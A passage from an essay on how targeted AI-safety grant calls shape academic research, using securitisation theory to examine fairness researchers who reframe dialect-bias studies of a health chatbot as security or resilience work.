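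A call for proposals may also influence the applicants it rejects. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) followed applicants to targeted calls from a Swedish foundation. The applicants moved towards the call's topic more than similar scientists who had not applied, and rejected applicants moved about as far as funded ones. The researchers could not fully rule out that both groups were already moving in that direction. If the effect is real, the Alignment Project may have influenced many of the at least 740 applicants it rejected.

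*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that pushing people into unfamiliar subjects could also lead to research with less impact. Myers is more optimistic, because productive scientists were more likely to pursue the targeted grants he studied, which may more than make up for the extra expense. The institute's alignment team had tried to spare academics such moves by translating its problems into the language of their own fields, but fairness researchers had to do the translating themselves.

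### When a problem becomes a security problem

In Myers's framework, security is one more topic that may be close to a scientist's work or far from it. Political scientists have argued that the word itself has effects. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known version of this argument, securitisation theory, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their view, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, and an audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then justify measures that people would reject in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

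The theory is useful here because it focuses on what needs protecting. The original dialect study is meant to protect dialect speakers and their right to equal treatment. The resilience version is meant to protect the population as a whole, and the safeguards version the public that might suffer if someone misused the chatbot. Almost the same experiment can serve any of these purposes, but what counts as a good result depends on whose interests it is meant to protect.

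Other parts of the theory fit badly. Kyle took bias off a list rather than calling it a threat, and filling in a web form for a research grant is far from emergency politics. The theory usually has leaders trying to convince the public, but if anyone turned fairness into a security issue, it was applicants trying to convince officials. Didier Bigo, a political sociologist, puts more weight on the routine work of security professionals than on dramatic speeches. Scoring criteria and monthly calls with a sponsor are much closer to what he describes.

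Wæver also argued that it is often better to take a problem out of security and return it to normal politics. By that reasoning, Kyle may have helped fairness researchers by leaving discrimination to other parts of government. Courts and regulators hear from the people affected, and a claimant can challenge a decision. A researcher who brings discrimination back under a security heading may win a grant but have to accept a security funder's conditions, such as limits on publication.

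Security politics can change what academics study as well as how they describe it. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) gives the example of Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics during tensions between the United States and China. The institute's calls did not put that kind of pressure on British academics, who could apply elsewhere or carry on without the grant.

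### Translation or a different question

Laudel, in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, distinguishes between strategies for getting money and changes to the content of research. Reframing can be either. One way to tell which is to ask what results would matter. Suppose the chatbot caught only 70% of emergencies, whether they were described in dialect or in standard English. From the same data, the fairness team would report no unequal treatment and the resilience team would report a serious danger, because they were answering different questions.

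For many sociotechnical researchers, reframing a proposal in security language probably does no harm. A study of nurses who stop checking an AI tool's advice fits under societal resilience without losing anything, because the institute wants to prevent over-reliance. The Turing team did not need to reframe its work at all. There is also evidence that researchers drift back to their old interests, so a year spent on somebody else's version of a problem need not end a career in fairness research.

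Fairness researchers lose more by rewording their proposals, because they study how groups compare, which is mostly a detail under the institute's headings. Rewording also makes the subject harder to see. If a team studies unequal health advice under a title about resilience, a minister reading the list of grants will find no fairness research and may conclude that nobody wanted to do any.

A team could try to keep its whole research question by splitting it between funders. The Alignment Project allowed applicants to have other funding if they declared it, and the Southampton team had combined its systemic grant with other public money. The dialect team might ask the institute to pay for tests of safeguards, and a research council to pay for the legal work and the partnership with dialect speakers. But it would need to win both grants. With a 7% chance at the institute and, say, a 25% chance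 at the research council, that would happen less than 2% of the time.
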